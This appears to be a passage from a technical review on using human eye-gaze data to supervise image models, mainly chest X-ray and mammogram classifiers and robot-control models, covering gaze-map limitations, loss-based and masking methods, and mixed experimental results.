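Biswas and colleagues say their simple rule is unreliable partly because drivers can use peripheral vision to notice a car beside them without looking at it. The review *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) concludes that peripheral vision plays a larger role in driving than researchers first thought.

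Radiologists also detect things away from the point of gaze. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which observers saw chest X-rays for 300 milliseconds, about the length of one fixation. Detection of nodules fell by half when the nodule was 5 degrees from the point of gaze, so observers still found some nodules outside the fovea. How far from the point of gaze a reader can detect a target depends on the target's size, its surroundings and the task, so no single smoothing width can turn fixations into a map of everything the reader saw.

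Experts also form an impression of the whole image before they search it. Kundel and Nodine showed radiologists X-rays for 200 milliseconds, too briefly for them to move their eyes. The radiologists classified about 70% of the images correctly, compared with nearly all of them when given unlimited time.

Radiologists can form this first impression of a mammogram without knowing where the abnormality is. Evans and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms for between 250 milliseconds and two seconds and asked whether each was normal or abnormal. Their answers were better than chance at every duration. When they also had to mark the most suspicious place on an outline of the breast, their marks were no better than chance, however confident they were. In later experiments, radiologists could still tell normal from abnormal when shown only the other breast of a woman with cancer, which contained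 no lesion. They could also do so from mammograms taken three years before the cancer became visible. Wu and Wolfe infer that the radiologists were responding to something abnormal in the texture of the tissue, and a gaze map cannot mark the location of such evidence because it has none.

The absence of a finding can be evidence too. A radiologist who calls an X-ray normal relies on there being no nodule, no collapsed lung and no fluid anywhere in it. Wu and Wolfe compare this with looking for a pepper grinder in a kitchen. A person who knows the kitchen checks the counter and the shelves, skips the floor, and can sensibly conclude that the grinder isn't there. Their evidence includes both the places they checked and their knowledge that the other places didn't need checking. Inspecting less of the image is a well-established sign of growing expertise, so on a normal image, the dark areas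 of an expert's gaze map include places the expert ruled out from experience or with peripheral vision.

### Long looks

Most gaze maps give more weight to places where people looked longer, which treats dwell time as a measure of importance. Brunyé and colleagues note that fixation length also depends on other factors, including how hard the region is to interpret and how long the viewer needs to plan the next eye movement. People also return to a place to resolve an ambiguity. In laboratory searches for several targets, they look again at targets they have already found, apparently to keep them in memory.

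The radiologists in Manning and colleagues' experiment spent longest on places they thought might contain a nodule, whether or not one was there. Nearly 80% of their positive decisions, both true and false, came after more than a second of looking, while they made 80% of their correct negative decisions within a second. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer detection*, a review of such studies, found that false alarms received the longest looks. Manning and colleagues suggest that normal structures can resemble nodules so closely that readers can't reliably tell them apart. A radiologist may therefore study a harmless blood vessel for several seconds before deciding that it is normal. The vessel would then be one of the brightest spots on the gaze map, even though its only role in the diagnosis was as something to rule out.

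Short looks are just as ambiguous. *Drivers' Visual Search Behavior Toward Vulnerable Road Users at Junctions* describes an experiment in which experienced car drivers fixated motorcycles for much less time than people who both drove cars and rode motorcycles. The researchers proposed that the car drivers hadn't realised they were looking at a motorcycle. But an expert may also look at something only briefly because they recognise it at once.

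### Clicktionary

*What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues at Brown University, 2017) introduced Clicktionary, a game for finding out which parts of an object people need to see to recognise it. One player sees a photograph and the other sees a blank screen. The first player drags a mouse over the photograph to reveal small patches of it to the second, who tries to name the object as early as possible. Averaging the revealed patches over many pairs of players gives an importance map. For a pair of glasses, the frame mattered more than the lenses.

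The players largely agreed with one another. When Linsley and colleagues split them into two random groups, the groups' maps had a rank correlation of 0.79 to 0.88. The players' maps barely correlated with maps of where people's eyes are likely to go, at 0.03 for those predicted by the fixation model DeepGaze II and 0.14 for the human maps in SALICON. The researchers conclude that the features people need to recognise an object differ from those that attract their eyes.

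The comparison is less direct than that conclusion suggests, since DeepGaze II only predicts fixations and the SALICON maps come from mouse movements. The SALICON participants also viewed the pictures freely, while the Clicktionary players were trying to get an object named, so the task may explain some of the difference. The importance maps are limited too, because they show what one player expected to help another, and each new patch had to lie close to the last. But the second player's correct answer shows that the revealed patches were enough to identify the object, which gaze maps can't show. The team later opened a larger online version, ClickMe, to collect maps for training models.

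### How well gaze locates findings

Gaze is still informative. Over many readers and images, and with a fixed task, experts look at abnormal places far more often than chance would predict. The clearest evidence comes from a lung CT study by Rubin and colleagues, in which radiologists searched only 26.7% of the lung on average, according to Diagnostic Imaging, yet the volume each of them searched contained between 86 and 143 of the 157 nodules. A random search of the same size would have included about 42 if the nodules were evenly spread. They probably weren't, so some of the advantage may come from knowing where nodules tend to occur rather than from anything the radiologists saw in the particular scan.

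In the same study, 990 of 992 correctly detected nodules lay within 50 pixels of a gaze point. For small nodules in CT, it seems readers almost always have to look at a finding to report it. The figure may be slightly too high, because people usually look at a place while they mark it. But looking was far from enough, since the least successful radiologist reported only 47 of the 100 nodules inside the volume they had searched, and the most successful reported 103 of 124.

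Dwell time is also evidence of what readers suspect. In Manning and colleagues' experiment, it explained 69% of the variation in radiologists' confidence in their positive decisions. Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski reduced radiologists' errors by showing them the places where they had looked for a long time without reporting anything. However, other kinds of eye-movement feedback have failed to help in other tasks.

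A pooled gaze map is best read as a map of places where the evidence might be. For small, localised abnormalities, it will usually include the abnormality, along with harmless lookalikes and places the readers checked and dismissed. For a diffuse abnormality or a normal image, it may not isolate the evidence. Adding more readers averages out individual habits and tracker error, but it can't remove a lookalike that most of them mistake for an abnormality.

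### What to record besides gaze

Separating the candidates from the evidence requires other records from the same reading, the most basic being the reader's answer. Without it, Kundel's team could not have distinguished nodules that clinicians looked at and reported from nodules they looked at and missed. The team also needed to know where the nodules really were.

Time-stamped dictation helps to connect fixations to particular findings, but only with further assumptions. In *Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements in Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, Pham, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the dictations in EGD and REFLACX to label which finding each fixation served. They could not rule out any of three accounts of how radiologists search, so they made three sets of labels. The first set is based on the assumption that radiologists look for all findings at once, the second that they work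 through a checklist, and the third that they scan the whole image briefly before concentrating on one finding. Suppose a radiologist fixates the heart early on and later reports an enlarged heart, consolidation and fluid around the lung. The fixation counts towards all three findings under the first assumption, but may count towards only one under the checklist assumption.

Marking the lesion removes much of this ambiguity. Manning and colleagues required their radiologists to give a location and a confidence rating from 1 to 4 for every nodule, so a correct answer based on the wrong spot did not count as a detection. REFLACX and GazeXPErT also include such marks. Marks can also show that a radiologist answered correctly without being able to locate the lesion. If Evans and colleagues had recorded only gaze and answers, they could have taken the last place a radiologist looked as the reason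 for a correct "abnormal", but the radiologists' marks were no more accurate than chance, which ruled this out.

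## Ways to use gaze as a training signal

Developers use gaze records in training in six main ways. They can penalise the model when its heatmap differs from the gaze map, train it to predict the gaze map as a second output, hide the parts of the image that nobody viewed, supply gaze as an input, pair images that people viewed in similar ways, or use the scanpath as the order of prediction. Most of these methods use gaze only during training, so the finished model runs without an eye tracker. The methods differ greatly in how much they limit what the model can learn from parts of the image that people did not look at.

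### A penalty on the distance between two maps

The most direct method adds a term to the loss, the number that training reduces:

L = L_task + λ KL(G‖S)

L_task measures the errors in the model's answers. G is the gaze map and S is the model's heatmap, both written as shares that add up to one over the same image patches. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far S is from G:

KL(G‖S) = Σⱼ Gⱼ ln(Gⱼ / Sⱼ)

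The gaze term is zero when the maps match and grows quickly when S gives little weight to a place where people looked a lot. λ sets how much this term counts.

Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, apply this loss to models that control robot arms using camera images and written instructions. Each training step works as follows:

1. Add up the gaze map's values inside each image patch and divide by the total, which gives G.
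2. Take S from the final layer of the model's vision-language part, as the attention weights from a summary of the instruction to the image patches.
3. Calculate the loss and adjust the model to reduce it.

Robot datasets rarely include eye tracking, so their gaze maps come from a network that predicts where people would look. After training, the robot no longer needs gaze data or the network.

Other developers measure the distance differently. *Co-Annotator* (2026), a paper on the eye disease age-related macular degeneration, uses the cross-entropy, −Σⱼ Gⱼ ln Sⱼ. This equals the KL divergence plus a constant that depends only on the gaze map, so it trains the model in the same way. *ChartGaze* (2025), which is about answering questions on charts, uses the squared difference between the maps and gives extra weight to the places where people looked most.

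The penalty can also act on an attribution map. In *Follow My Eye*, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to grade arthritis on knee X-rays and compared the gaze maps with class activation maps (CAM). CAM is a forerunner of Grad-CAM that takes each feature map's weight from the classifier's final layer instead of from gradients. In the main experiments, only 100 of the 200 to 1,000 training images had gaze maps. This is possible because developers can leave out the penalty for images without gaze.

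Wang and colleagues also let training set the strength of the penalty:

L_gaze = m / (2σ²) + ln σ

Here m is the average squared difference between the CAM and the gaze map, and σ is a number that the model learns. A larger σ weakens the penalty but raises the loss through the ln σ term. For a given m, the loss is lowest when σ² = m, which makes the multiplier on the squared difference 1/(2m), or 12.5 if m is 0.04 and about 3.1 if m is 0.16. The penalty is therefore weaker when the gaze maps are hard to match. But the whole dataset shares one σ, so a single bad recording can't be given less weight than the others.

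### The loss on four patches

Suppose an image has four patches and the gaze map is G = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). If the model spreads its attention evenly, with 0.25 on each patch, the penalty is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.25) + 3 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.25) = 0.721 − 0.275 = 0.446 nats

(A nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms.) If attention moves to (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15), the penalty becomes

0.7 ln(0.7/0.55) + 3 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.15) = 0.169 − 0.122 = 0.047 nats

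Attention concentrated on the wrong patch, (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), would cost 1.168 nats.

Attention weights come from a softmax over scores, and the penalty changes with each patch's score at a rate of Sⱼ − Gⱼ. When attention is even across the four patches, the rates are −0.45 for the first patch and +0.15 for each of the others. Training therefore raises the first patch's score and lowers the other three a third as fast. Once attention reaches (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15), the rates have shrunk to −0.15 and +0.05, so the adjustments get smaller as the attention map approaches the gaze map.

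The right λ depends on how much following gaze raises the task loss. Suppose some useful evidence lies outside the first patch, so moving from even attention to (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15) raises the task loss from 0.60 to 0.65. The move reduces the KL divergence by 0.399, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above 0.05/0.399, or about 0.125. With λ = 0.001, the move would lower the gaze term by only 0.0004, and the model would train almost as if it had no gaze data. With λ = 10, the move would lower the gaze term by 3.99, and the model would give up much of its accuracy to reproduce the gaze map, including any tracker error and any long looks at harmless structures.

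These thresholds don't carry over to other models, because they depend on the size of the task loss. In Pani and Yang's robot experiments, a λ of 0.001 worked best, 0.01 did about as well as training without gaze, and 10 halved the success rate. It makes sense to choose λ by accuracy on held-out images rather than by gaze agreement, since a larger λ tends to raise agreement even when it makes the answers less accurate.

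### Matching gaze without using the same evidence

A model can satisfy a penalty on its attention weights without changing what its output depends on. A transformer multiplies each patch's value by its attention weight and passes on the sum. Suppose there are four patches, each value is a single number, and every value is zero except that of the second patch, which shows a chest drain. If the drain's value is 4 and attention is even, the sum is 0.25 × 4 = 1. When training moves attention to (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15), the sum drops to 0.6, but the model can restore it to 1 by raising the drain's value to 6.67. The penalty falls from 0.446 to 0.047, but the output is the same and still depends entirely on the drain.

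Real models have more routes like this. Information passes between patches in the earlier layers, so by the final layer, the numbers for a patch people viewed may already contain information about the drain. Pani and Yang penalise only the final layer's attention from the instruction to the image, but the part of the model that produces movements can also take input directly from the image patches.

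*Gaze-VLM* (2025) reports that, with a penalty added, 68% of the model's ten most attended patches fell within the human gaze area, up from 42%. This is good evidence that the penalty changed the final layer's attention, as intended. Only an intervention test could show that the model's answers came to depend on those patches.

A penalty on a CAM is harder to evade because, in Wang and colleagues' network, the score for a class is the average of its map, which means the bright cells supply the score. However, each cell of the last feature maps depends on a large area of the image, so a bright cell at the edge of the lung may reflect a drain some distance away.

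### A second output that predicts the gaze map

In the second approach, a shared network extracts features from the image and passes them to two branches. One branch produces the answer, and the other produces Ĝ, a prediction of the gaze map:

L = L_task + λ L_map(G, Ĝ)

L_map can be the cross-entropy, −Σⱼ Gⱼ ln Ĝⱼ, or another measure of distance. Karargyris and colleagues trained such a model on their own recordings. In *Eyes on the Image* (2025), the second branch produces a 14 by 14 map, and the loss combines squared error, KL divergence, correlation and the distance between the two maps' centres of mass. The weight of each term varies with the density and spread of the fixations, so poor gaze maps count for less.

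This kind of training forces the shared features to contain enough information to predict where people looked, but it doesn't restrict which of those features the answer branch uses. The network could learn some features that predict gaze and others that detect drains, then answer from the drains alone. Researchers hope that features useful for predicting gaze will also be useful for diagnosis, especially when there are few labelled images.

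The model needs no gaze data at deployment, so developers can either remove the second branch or keep it to display a map. *Eyes on the Image* calls this an attention map. It is a prediction of human gaze, so high agreement with actual gaze shows only that the prediction is good. Users who see the map may mistake it for an explanation of the answer.

### Masking what nobody viewed

Unlike a penalty on attention, masking removes information from the image itself. The model trains on I × M, where I is the image and M is a mask that is close to one where people looked and close to zero elsewhere. If a drain lies where the mask is exactly zero, the model can't learn to rely on it from that image.

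Kittisut and colleagues, whose mask formula appears above, train in two stages. They first train the whole network on darkened X-rays, then freeze most of it and train new final layers on the original X-rays. The finished model takes whole images as input, so it needs no gaze data. The second stage prepares the model for bright regions, which were rare in the first, but it also reintroduces any shortcut visible in the full image. The frozen layers can't adapt to the shortcut, but the new final layers can still use any part of it that the frozen layers already detect.

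Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning*, remove whole patches. They divide each image into 196 patches, keep the 49 with the highest gaze values and set the numbers representing the others to zero:

z̃ⱼ = mⱼ zⱼ, where mⱼ is 1 for a kept patch and 0 for any other

However, they add the original numbers for every patch back in before the last layer, to preserve the background and the relations between patches. A drain outside the mask can therefore still influence the output through the last layer.

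Masking can also remove real evidence, including anything experts took in without fixating it. Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge this loss and try to reduce it by turning each of many readings into a separate training image. The same X-ray appears about 71 times in the full set with different parts visible, so evidence that one reader skipped may be visible in another reader's image. Evidence that no reader fixated is still lost, and masking doesn't remove a shortcut that the readers did look at.

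The shape of the mask can create a new shortcut. In *Mining Gaze for Contrastive Learning toward Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) noticed that their radiologist's gaze was often scattered when a breast mass was benign and concentrated when it was malignant. A model trained on masked images could learn to tell the two apart by the size of the visible area, but that clue is missing when the model receives whole images.

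### Gaze as an input or a mark

Developers can also give the gaze record to the model along with the image, so that the output becomes f(I, G) instead of f(I). Wu and colleagues supply the gaze volume as an extra channel to a network that outlines tumours in PET/CT scans. In the simpler of two versions in *Eyes on the Image*, a recurrent network converts the list of fixations into a set of numbers, which the model combines with its other features. Both models are trained only on the ordinary task loss, which doesn't require them to use the gaze or to focus on the places it indicates.

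Such a model needs gaze at deployment too. That may be acceptable if a radiologist is reading the scan anyway, but the output is then not an independent second opinion, because the gaze already reflects what the radiologist suspects. Wu and colleagues warn of a related problem in evaluating these models. The same kind of reader produced both their gaze data and the reference outlines, so shared human biases could explain some of the apparent benefit.

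In *Gaze Prompts*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs no eye tracker at deployment. They recorded the gaze of people operating a robot through a virtual-reality headset, and drew a crosshair at the gaze point on every training image from the robot's head camera. They also trained a separate small network, using the cross-entropy loss given above, to predict the gaze map from the three latest images and the written instruction. When the robot works alone, this network estimates the gaze point, and the software draws the crosshair there.

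The most common failure is a misplaced crosshair. The robot's model trains with recorded gaze but runs with predicted gaze, which is off by an average of about 10 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide. Zhou and colleagues show the crosshair even when the prediction is uncertain, so it looks the same whether the prediction is good or bad.

Crosshairs helped more than Pani and Yang's penalty in the tests that compared them. Training with the crosshair and then removing it at deployment lowered success on the one task tested. This intervention suggests that the robot's actions depended on the mark. A further test would be needed to show whether they depended on the right features of the object beneath it.

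### Similar gaze, similar images

Contrastive learning trains a network, usually before it sees any diagnostic labels, to represent related images by similar lists of numbers. The related images, called positive pairs, are normally two altered copies of one image, for instance cropped in different ways. Zhao and colleagues add pairs of different images that a radiologist viewed in a similar way:

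L = Σ 1[Aᵢⱼ ≥ t] D(f(xᵢ), f(x̂ⱼ)) / Σ 1[Aᵢⱼ ≥ t]

Aᵢⱼ is the similarity of the gaze records for images i and j, and 1[Aᵢⱼ ≥ t] is 1 when that similarity reaches a threshold t and 0 otherwise. Zhao and colleagues set t to 0.7. D is the contrastive loss for the two representations, which in the simplest case is the distance between them. x̂ⱼ is an altered copy of image j, and both sums run over all pairs in a batch.

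They measure similarity in three ways. For mammograms, they compare either the fixation sequences, by shape, length, direction, position and duration, or the gaze maps, by total viewing time and spread. For dental X-rays, where each tooth appears in roughly the same place, they reduce each gaze map to a 64-bit code of its rough layout.

The comparison by time and spread averages two similarities, each equal to one minus the ratio of the difference to the larger value. If the radiologist viewed one mammogram for 10 seconds and another for 8, the similarity in time is 0.8. If the spread was 2.0 on one and 1.0 on the other, the similarity in spread is 0.5, and the average of 0.65 is too low for the two images to count as related. If the second spread was 1.5, the average would be 0.775 and they would count as related.

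This measure ignores position and everything visible in the image, so it can easily pair a hard but normal mammogram with one that shows a benign mass. To reduce such false pairs, Zhao and colleagues accept each pair that passes the threshold with a probability of only 0.5, which halves the number of both false and true pairs.

Zhao and colleagues pair images by gaze rather than by diagnostic label because medical datasets have very few classes, so labels would produce too many pairs, and because two mammograms of the same grade may contain quite different abnormalities. Gaze offers finer distinctions and is needed only during this early stage of training. But the method only influences which images the network represents as similar. It doesn't restrict which part of an image the similarity is based on, so the network could represent two X-rays as similar because both show a drain.

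### The scanpath as an order of prediction

The methods described so far mostly discard the order of the fixations. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A World Model of Radiologist Reading for Medical Image Representation Learning*, build their training task around it. They assign each fixation to an image patch and keep only the first visit to each, which gives an ordered list of n patches. The model then uses the patches visited so far to predict the features of the next one:

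L_next = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ d(ẑᵢ, zᵢ), for i = 2, …, n

ẑᵢ is the prediction made from patches 1 to i − 1, zᵢ holds the actual features of patch i, and d measures the error. The actual features come from a slowly updated copy of the network, so that the target stays stable during training. A second term of equal weight trains the model to predict the features of the patches that the radiologist never fixated, since an expert may skip a region because it is normal. After training, the model works from the image alone.

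Li and colleagues found that the real order worked better than a random order or a row-by-row order. But their list leaves out return visits, so it loses part of the real order. *Seeing through experts' eyes* presents another chest X-ray model, GazeX, which learns to reproduce radiologists' viewing paths.

Fixations can be turned into written reasoning for training a vision-language model. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) recorded where people looked while they answered questions about charts, counted objects and searched pictures. They gave a large model the image, the question and the fixations, but not the answer, and had it write a chain of reasoning in which every step points to a place in the image. They generated 25 chains per recording and discarded any that were wrong, repetitive or self-contradictory. They then trained a smaller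 model to reproduce the remaining chains. Once trained, this model needs only the image and the question.

The main risk is copying people too closely. Chains with a step for every fixation produced a less accurate model than chains in which the large model could skip fixations and add other places. Sarch and colleagues point out that people often look back at something instead of remembering it, which a model with different memory limits does not need to copy. The wording of each step is also the large model's guess at what the fixation was for, so the smaller model learns human locations paired with machine-written reasons.

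### Choosing a method

Masking protects most directly against a shortcut that experts don't look at, provided the real evidence is small and local. A penalty is easier to add to an existing model and works when only some images have gaze data, but it gives a weaker guarantee about what the output depends on.

| Method | What it constrains | Gaze at deployment | Typical failure | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
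| Heatmap penalty | The chosen heatmap | No | The heatmap matches gaze but the output depends on something else | Existing models, or datasets with gaze for only some images |
| Predicted gaze map | The information in shared features | No | Users mistake the predicted gaze for an explanation | Cases where a forecast of expert gaze is useful in itself |
| Masking | The image content available in training | No, if the model also learns to handle whole images | The mask hides real evidence, or its shape reveals the answer | Small, local findings viewed by several readers |
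| Gaze as input or mark | Nothing directly | Yes, recorded or predicted | Misplaced gaze misleads the model | Settings with a person already looking, or a reliable gaze predictor |
| Pairs with similar gaze | Which images have similar representations | No | Unrelated images become pairs | Many images with gaze but few with detailed labels |
| Scanpath order | The sequence of predictions or reasoning steps | No | The model copies habits that come from human limits | Tasks that require gathering evidence in several steps |

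## Training results in radiology

Researchers measure the value of gaze supervision by training the same model twice on the same images, once with gaze records and once without. On medical images, the reported differences range from slightly negative to almost ten percentage points. The gaze records usually come from very few people, between one and six radiologists in the experiments described here. Many papers also introduce a new network or training method, so gaze may account for only part of the improvement they report.

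### Classifiers from 2021 to 2023

In 2021, Saab, Hooper and colleagues trained a classifier to detect pneumothorax and also to predict a few numbers summarising how a radiologist had viewed each image. They called this approach observational supervision. Their main set of gaze data came from three radiologists and 1,170 chest X-rays, 268 of which show a pneumothorax. In *Shedding light on ai in radiology*, a systematic review of 60 studies, Neves, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) point out that almost all other classifiers of this kind learned from gaze maps instead of summary numbers.

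Wang and colleagues ran a broader set of comparisons on knee X-rays. Their classifiers had to assign one of five arthritis grades, from 0 for a normal knee to 4 for the most severe disease. Two radiologists, with two and five years of experience, supplied gaze maps for 100 training images, all of diseased knees. The team then tested every model on 1,000 other images. With 400 training images, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers, rose from 49.3% without gaze to 54.2% with it, and the average error fell from 0.75 to 0.67 grades. (A model that called every knee normal would have scored 38.5%.)

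Gaze also improved the other two networks the team tried by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, at every training-set size from 200 to 1,000 images. When they trained ResNet-50 on 400 images, the gap between its performance on training images and on held-out images was smaller with gaze, which suggests that the network was memorising less.

Other figures in the same paper make the size of the effect uncertain. For ResNet-50 with 1,000 training images and 100 gaze maps, Wang and colleagues report an accuracy of 64.9% in one comparison and 61.7% in another, against 61.6% without gaze. With 400 training images, doubling the number of gaze maps to 200 lowered accuracy from 54.2% to 52.8%, and doubling the number of hand-drawn boxes around the diseased area lowered it from 54.4% to 49.8%. More location information shouldn't normally make a classifier worse, so chance differences between training runs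 may be as large as many of the reported gains.

With 400 training images, 100 gaze maps did as well as 100 boxes, and neither kind of annotation was consistently better at other sizes. But recording gaze took the radiologists 31 to 60% less time than drawing boxes, depending on the grade.

Ma and colleagues used masking to hide all but the most-viewed quarter of each image from ViT-S, a small transformer. One radiologist with ten years of experience viewed 410 mammograms to provide the gaze data. The model's accuracy in distinguishing normal tissue, benign masses and malignant masses rose from 83.1% to 92.8%. On the X-rays for which Saab's team had recorded gaze, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 85.6%, but the AUC did not improve (0.745 without gaze and 0.741 with it).

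The gain on mammograms looks less impressive beside other networks. Transformers tend to do poorly on small datasets, and ResNet-50 reached 91.6% without gaze, a difference of one image from the gaze-trained transformer in a test set of about 83. The test was also easier than reading a mammogram, because the models never had to find a mass in a whole breast. Ma and colleagues used cropped images and centred each test crop on the mass if there was one.

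A comparison of masks gives the best evidence that gaze itself mattered. When Ma and colleagues chose the same number of patches using a Grad-CAM heatmap instead of gaze, accuracy on mammograms stayed at 83.1%, so hiding three-quarters of the image was not enough to produce the gain. The shape of the gaze mask also mattered, since a single square block around the most-viewed point lowered accuracy to 79.5%.

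Ma and colleagues also trained ResNets on both datasets with the gaze penalty that Wang and colleagues had used on knee X-rays, but they did not see the steady improvement found on knees. For ResNet-18, which is smaller than ResNet-50, the penalty raised accuracy by 2.4 points on mammograms and lowered it by 1.7 on chest X-rays. For ResNet-50, it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on mammograms and raised it by 1.7 on chest X-rays.

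*GazeGNN* (2023) presents another chest X-ray classifier, which combines gaze with a graph neural network, a type of network that represents data as points joined by links. The paper argues that gaze is useful because organs, blood vessels and muscles overlap on a flat X-ray and have similar brightness, so a classifier that learns from images alone can easily confuse normal and abnormal tissue. If that is right, gaze should help most when a network has trouble learning the relevant features by itself.

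### Did gaze remove a shortcut?

Ma and colleagues argue that gaze not only improved their transformer's accuracy but also stopped it from relying on shortcuts. As evidence, they reviewed the Grad-CAM maps for all 410 mammograms and judged the gaze-trained model's map significantly better in 264. They considered that the map had moved away from a shortcut, such as the edge of the background, in 151 of these cases and marked relevant tissue more strongly in the other 113.

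This is evidence that the heatmaps moved to places the researchers found more sensible, but much weaker evidence about what the predictions depended on. Ma and colleagues did not alter the background to see whether the predictions changed, and the hidden patches could still affect the output through the model's last layer.

They also did not test the model on images from another hospital, although their own example of a dangerous shortcut is a failure of that kind. A pneumonia classifier had learned to recognise a metal marker specific to one hospital's X-rays. It did well on images from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, and much worse elsewhere. If the gaze-trained model had kept its accuracy at a new hospital while the same model trained without gaze lost it, that would have supported the shortcut claim far better than a change in heatmaps.

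### Studies that found no benefit

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions even from the same recordings. Karargyris and colleagues tried two ways of using EGD, their recordings of one radiologist. In the first, the classifier received a time-ordered series of gaze maps along with the X-ray, which improved AUC by 4% according to *EyeXNet* (Hsieh, Luís and colleagues, 2024). In the second, the classifier received only the X-ray and learned to predict the gaze map as a second output, which did not make it more accurate.

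In 2022, Agnihotri, Ketabi and Khalvati repeated both experiments with cross-validation, which divides the images into several parts and tests on each in turn, so the result depends less on which images are in the test set. According to Neves and colleagues, the repeat invalidated the earlier gain, and Agnihotri's team concluded that gaze data was not worth the effort of collecting.

Watanabe and colleagues, a team that included two of the same researchers, then got the second approach to work. They penalized the distance between the gaze map and a heatmap from the part of the network that extracts features, and classification improved. A plausible explanation, from Neves and colleagues, is that without the penalty, the layers that draw the predicted gaze map can learn to do so alone and leave the features used for diagnosis almost unchanged. The penalty applies the gaze signal directly to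 those features.

Three other studies in the review found little or no benefit:

- Kim found that heatmaps closer to the gaze maps went with better classification, but adding gaze to the training did not improve performance.
- Luís, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Eye-Gaze Data into CXR DL Approaches*, supplied gaze maps to a network that locates abnormalities on chest X-rays, and found no advantage over using the images alone.
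- Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues used gaze to label the locations of abnormalities in REFLACX. The labels did not improve classification.

The last study is less negative than the others. Its gaze-trained model located abnormalities better than a model trained without location labels, but worse than one trained with hand-drawn ellipses. Neves and colleagues still count it among the studies that failed to improve detection, which seems too harsh.

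Other teams reported clear gains. For example, Bhattacharya and colleagues trained one network to predict gaze maps and used its predictions to guide a second network, so most training images needed no eye tracking. According to the review, classification improved on every dataset they tried.

Neves and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences in how researchers process gaze, which networks they choose and what task they set. They also suspect the data, because REFLACX, which both Luís's team and Bigolin Lanfredi's team used, includes fixations that radiologists made while operating the on-screen controls. Van Sonsbeek and colleagues got their worst results on REFLACX, even though it has about three times as much data as EGD.

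These explanations are reasonable, but the review cannot test them because the studies differ in several of these respects at once. Its broader conclusion, that accuracy and human-like heatmaps improve together, also conflicts with some of its own evidence. In experiments by the teams of Karargyris, Agnihotri and Bigolin Lanfredi, training moved the model's maps closer to the radiologists' gaze without making its classifications more accurate. Kim's result also suggests that the two do not always improve together. Gaze agreement and accuracy can be correlated across a set of models or images even if raising one does not improve the other.

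### EyeXNet and the timing of fixations

Hsieh and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the review and on Luís's study, attribute the disagreement mainly to the use of unprocessed gaze data. Radiologists in these datasets first look at an X-ray in silence and then dictate what they see. Hsieh and colleagues argue that the silent search adds noise, while fixations during dictation fall more often on abnormalities. They therefore made gaze maps only from fixations while the radiologist was speaking.

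The idea comes from an analysis of EGD by Moreira and colleagues. Hsieh and colleagues cite it as evidence that radiologists concentrate on the important regions while they speak. However, the review, which shares authors with that analysis, says it also found that gaze patterns were fairly universal during the search but arbitrary during the dictation.

Hsieh and colleagues trained detectors to locate five kinds of finding on REFLACX images, such as an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs. They used 2,122 pairs of images and gaze maps for training and 455 for testing, and tried eight networks. In each network, one branch processed the X-ray and another the gaze map, and the detector used the sum of their features.

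Gaze data raised average recall, the share of real abnormalities that the model found, in five of the eight networks. It raised average precision, the share of the model's marks that were correct, in six. In seven, it also raised the share of abnormalities found when averaged over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 false marks per image.

The benefit of gaze depended heavily on the network. On the third measure, RegNet, the weakest network without gaze, improved most, from 0.688 to 0.782. DenseNet-161, the strongest without gaze, fell from 0.820 to 0.775, so the best score in *EyeXNet* came from a network that didn't use gaze. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that the gaze map is redundant for DenseNet because the network already extracts enough from the image. Redundancy could explain a lack of improvement, but not a loss of 4.5 points, unless the gaze map also introduced noise.

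The experiment does not show that selecting fixations by time caused the gains, because Hsieh and colleagues did not train the same networks on all the fixations. They cite Luís's study instead, in which a similar detector did better without gaze, but the two studies may differ in other ways. They also overstate the opposition to using gaze. Of the three papers they cite as arguing against it, only Agnihotri's is about gaze. Judging by their titles, the other two are about methods for visualising neural networks.

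Another problem is that the detectors received gaze at test time as well as during training, and the radiologists who supplied the gaze also drew the ellipses that defined the correct locations. Where a radiologist looked while describing an abnormality is a strong hint about where that radiologist would draw an ellipse, yet most of the networks gained surprisingly little from it.

Disagreement over the correct answers may have hidden part of the benefit. More than 30% of the REFLACX annotations for the five findings differed from the original hospital reports, although only 16% did for fluid in the lungs. When two other experienced radiologists reviewed some of the test images, their diagnoses seldom matched the annotations.

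### CoGaze

*Seeing Like Radiologists* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) presents CoGaze, which uses gaze only in pretraining, when a model learns general features from a large collection of images before developers adapt it to particular tasks. The collection contained 240,422 chest X-rays, and only 1,711 cases (0.7%) had gaze data. The gaze data came from six radiologists in the EGD and REFLACX datasets.

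For cases with gaze recordings, CoGaze's pretraining makes the features of a radiologist's dictated words resemble those of the image patches the radiologist viewed while saying them. The rest of pretraining matches X-rays with their written reports and with labels for 14 findings. CoGaze also takes in the patient's history and the reason for the X-ray.

Liu and colleagues tested CoGaze on several tasks, including writing reports. They used a program to identify which of the 14 findings each generated report mentioned, and compared the result with the radiologist's own report. They summarised the comparison as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. CoGaze scored 0.525, and the best earlier models scored 0.505.

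Part of that lead comes from gaze. A version of CoGaze that learned only by matching images with reports scored 0.507. Adding gaze raised the score by 1.5 points to 0.522, and then adding the labels for findings raised it to 0.525. Clinical context had a larger effect, since removing it from the full model lowered the score by 2.6 points.

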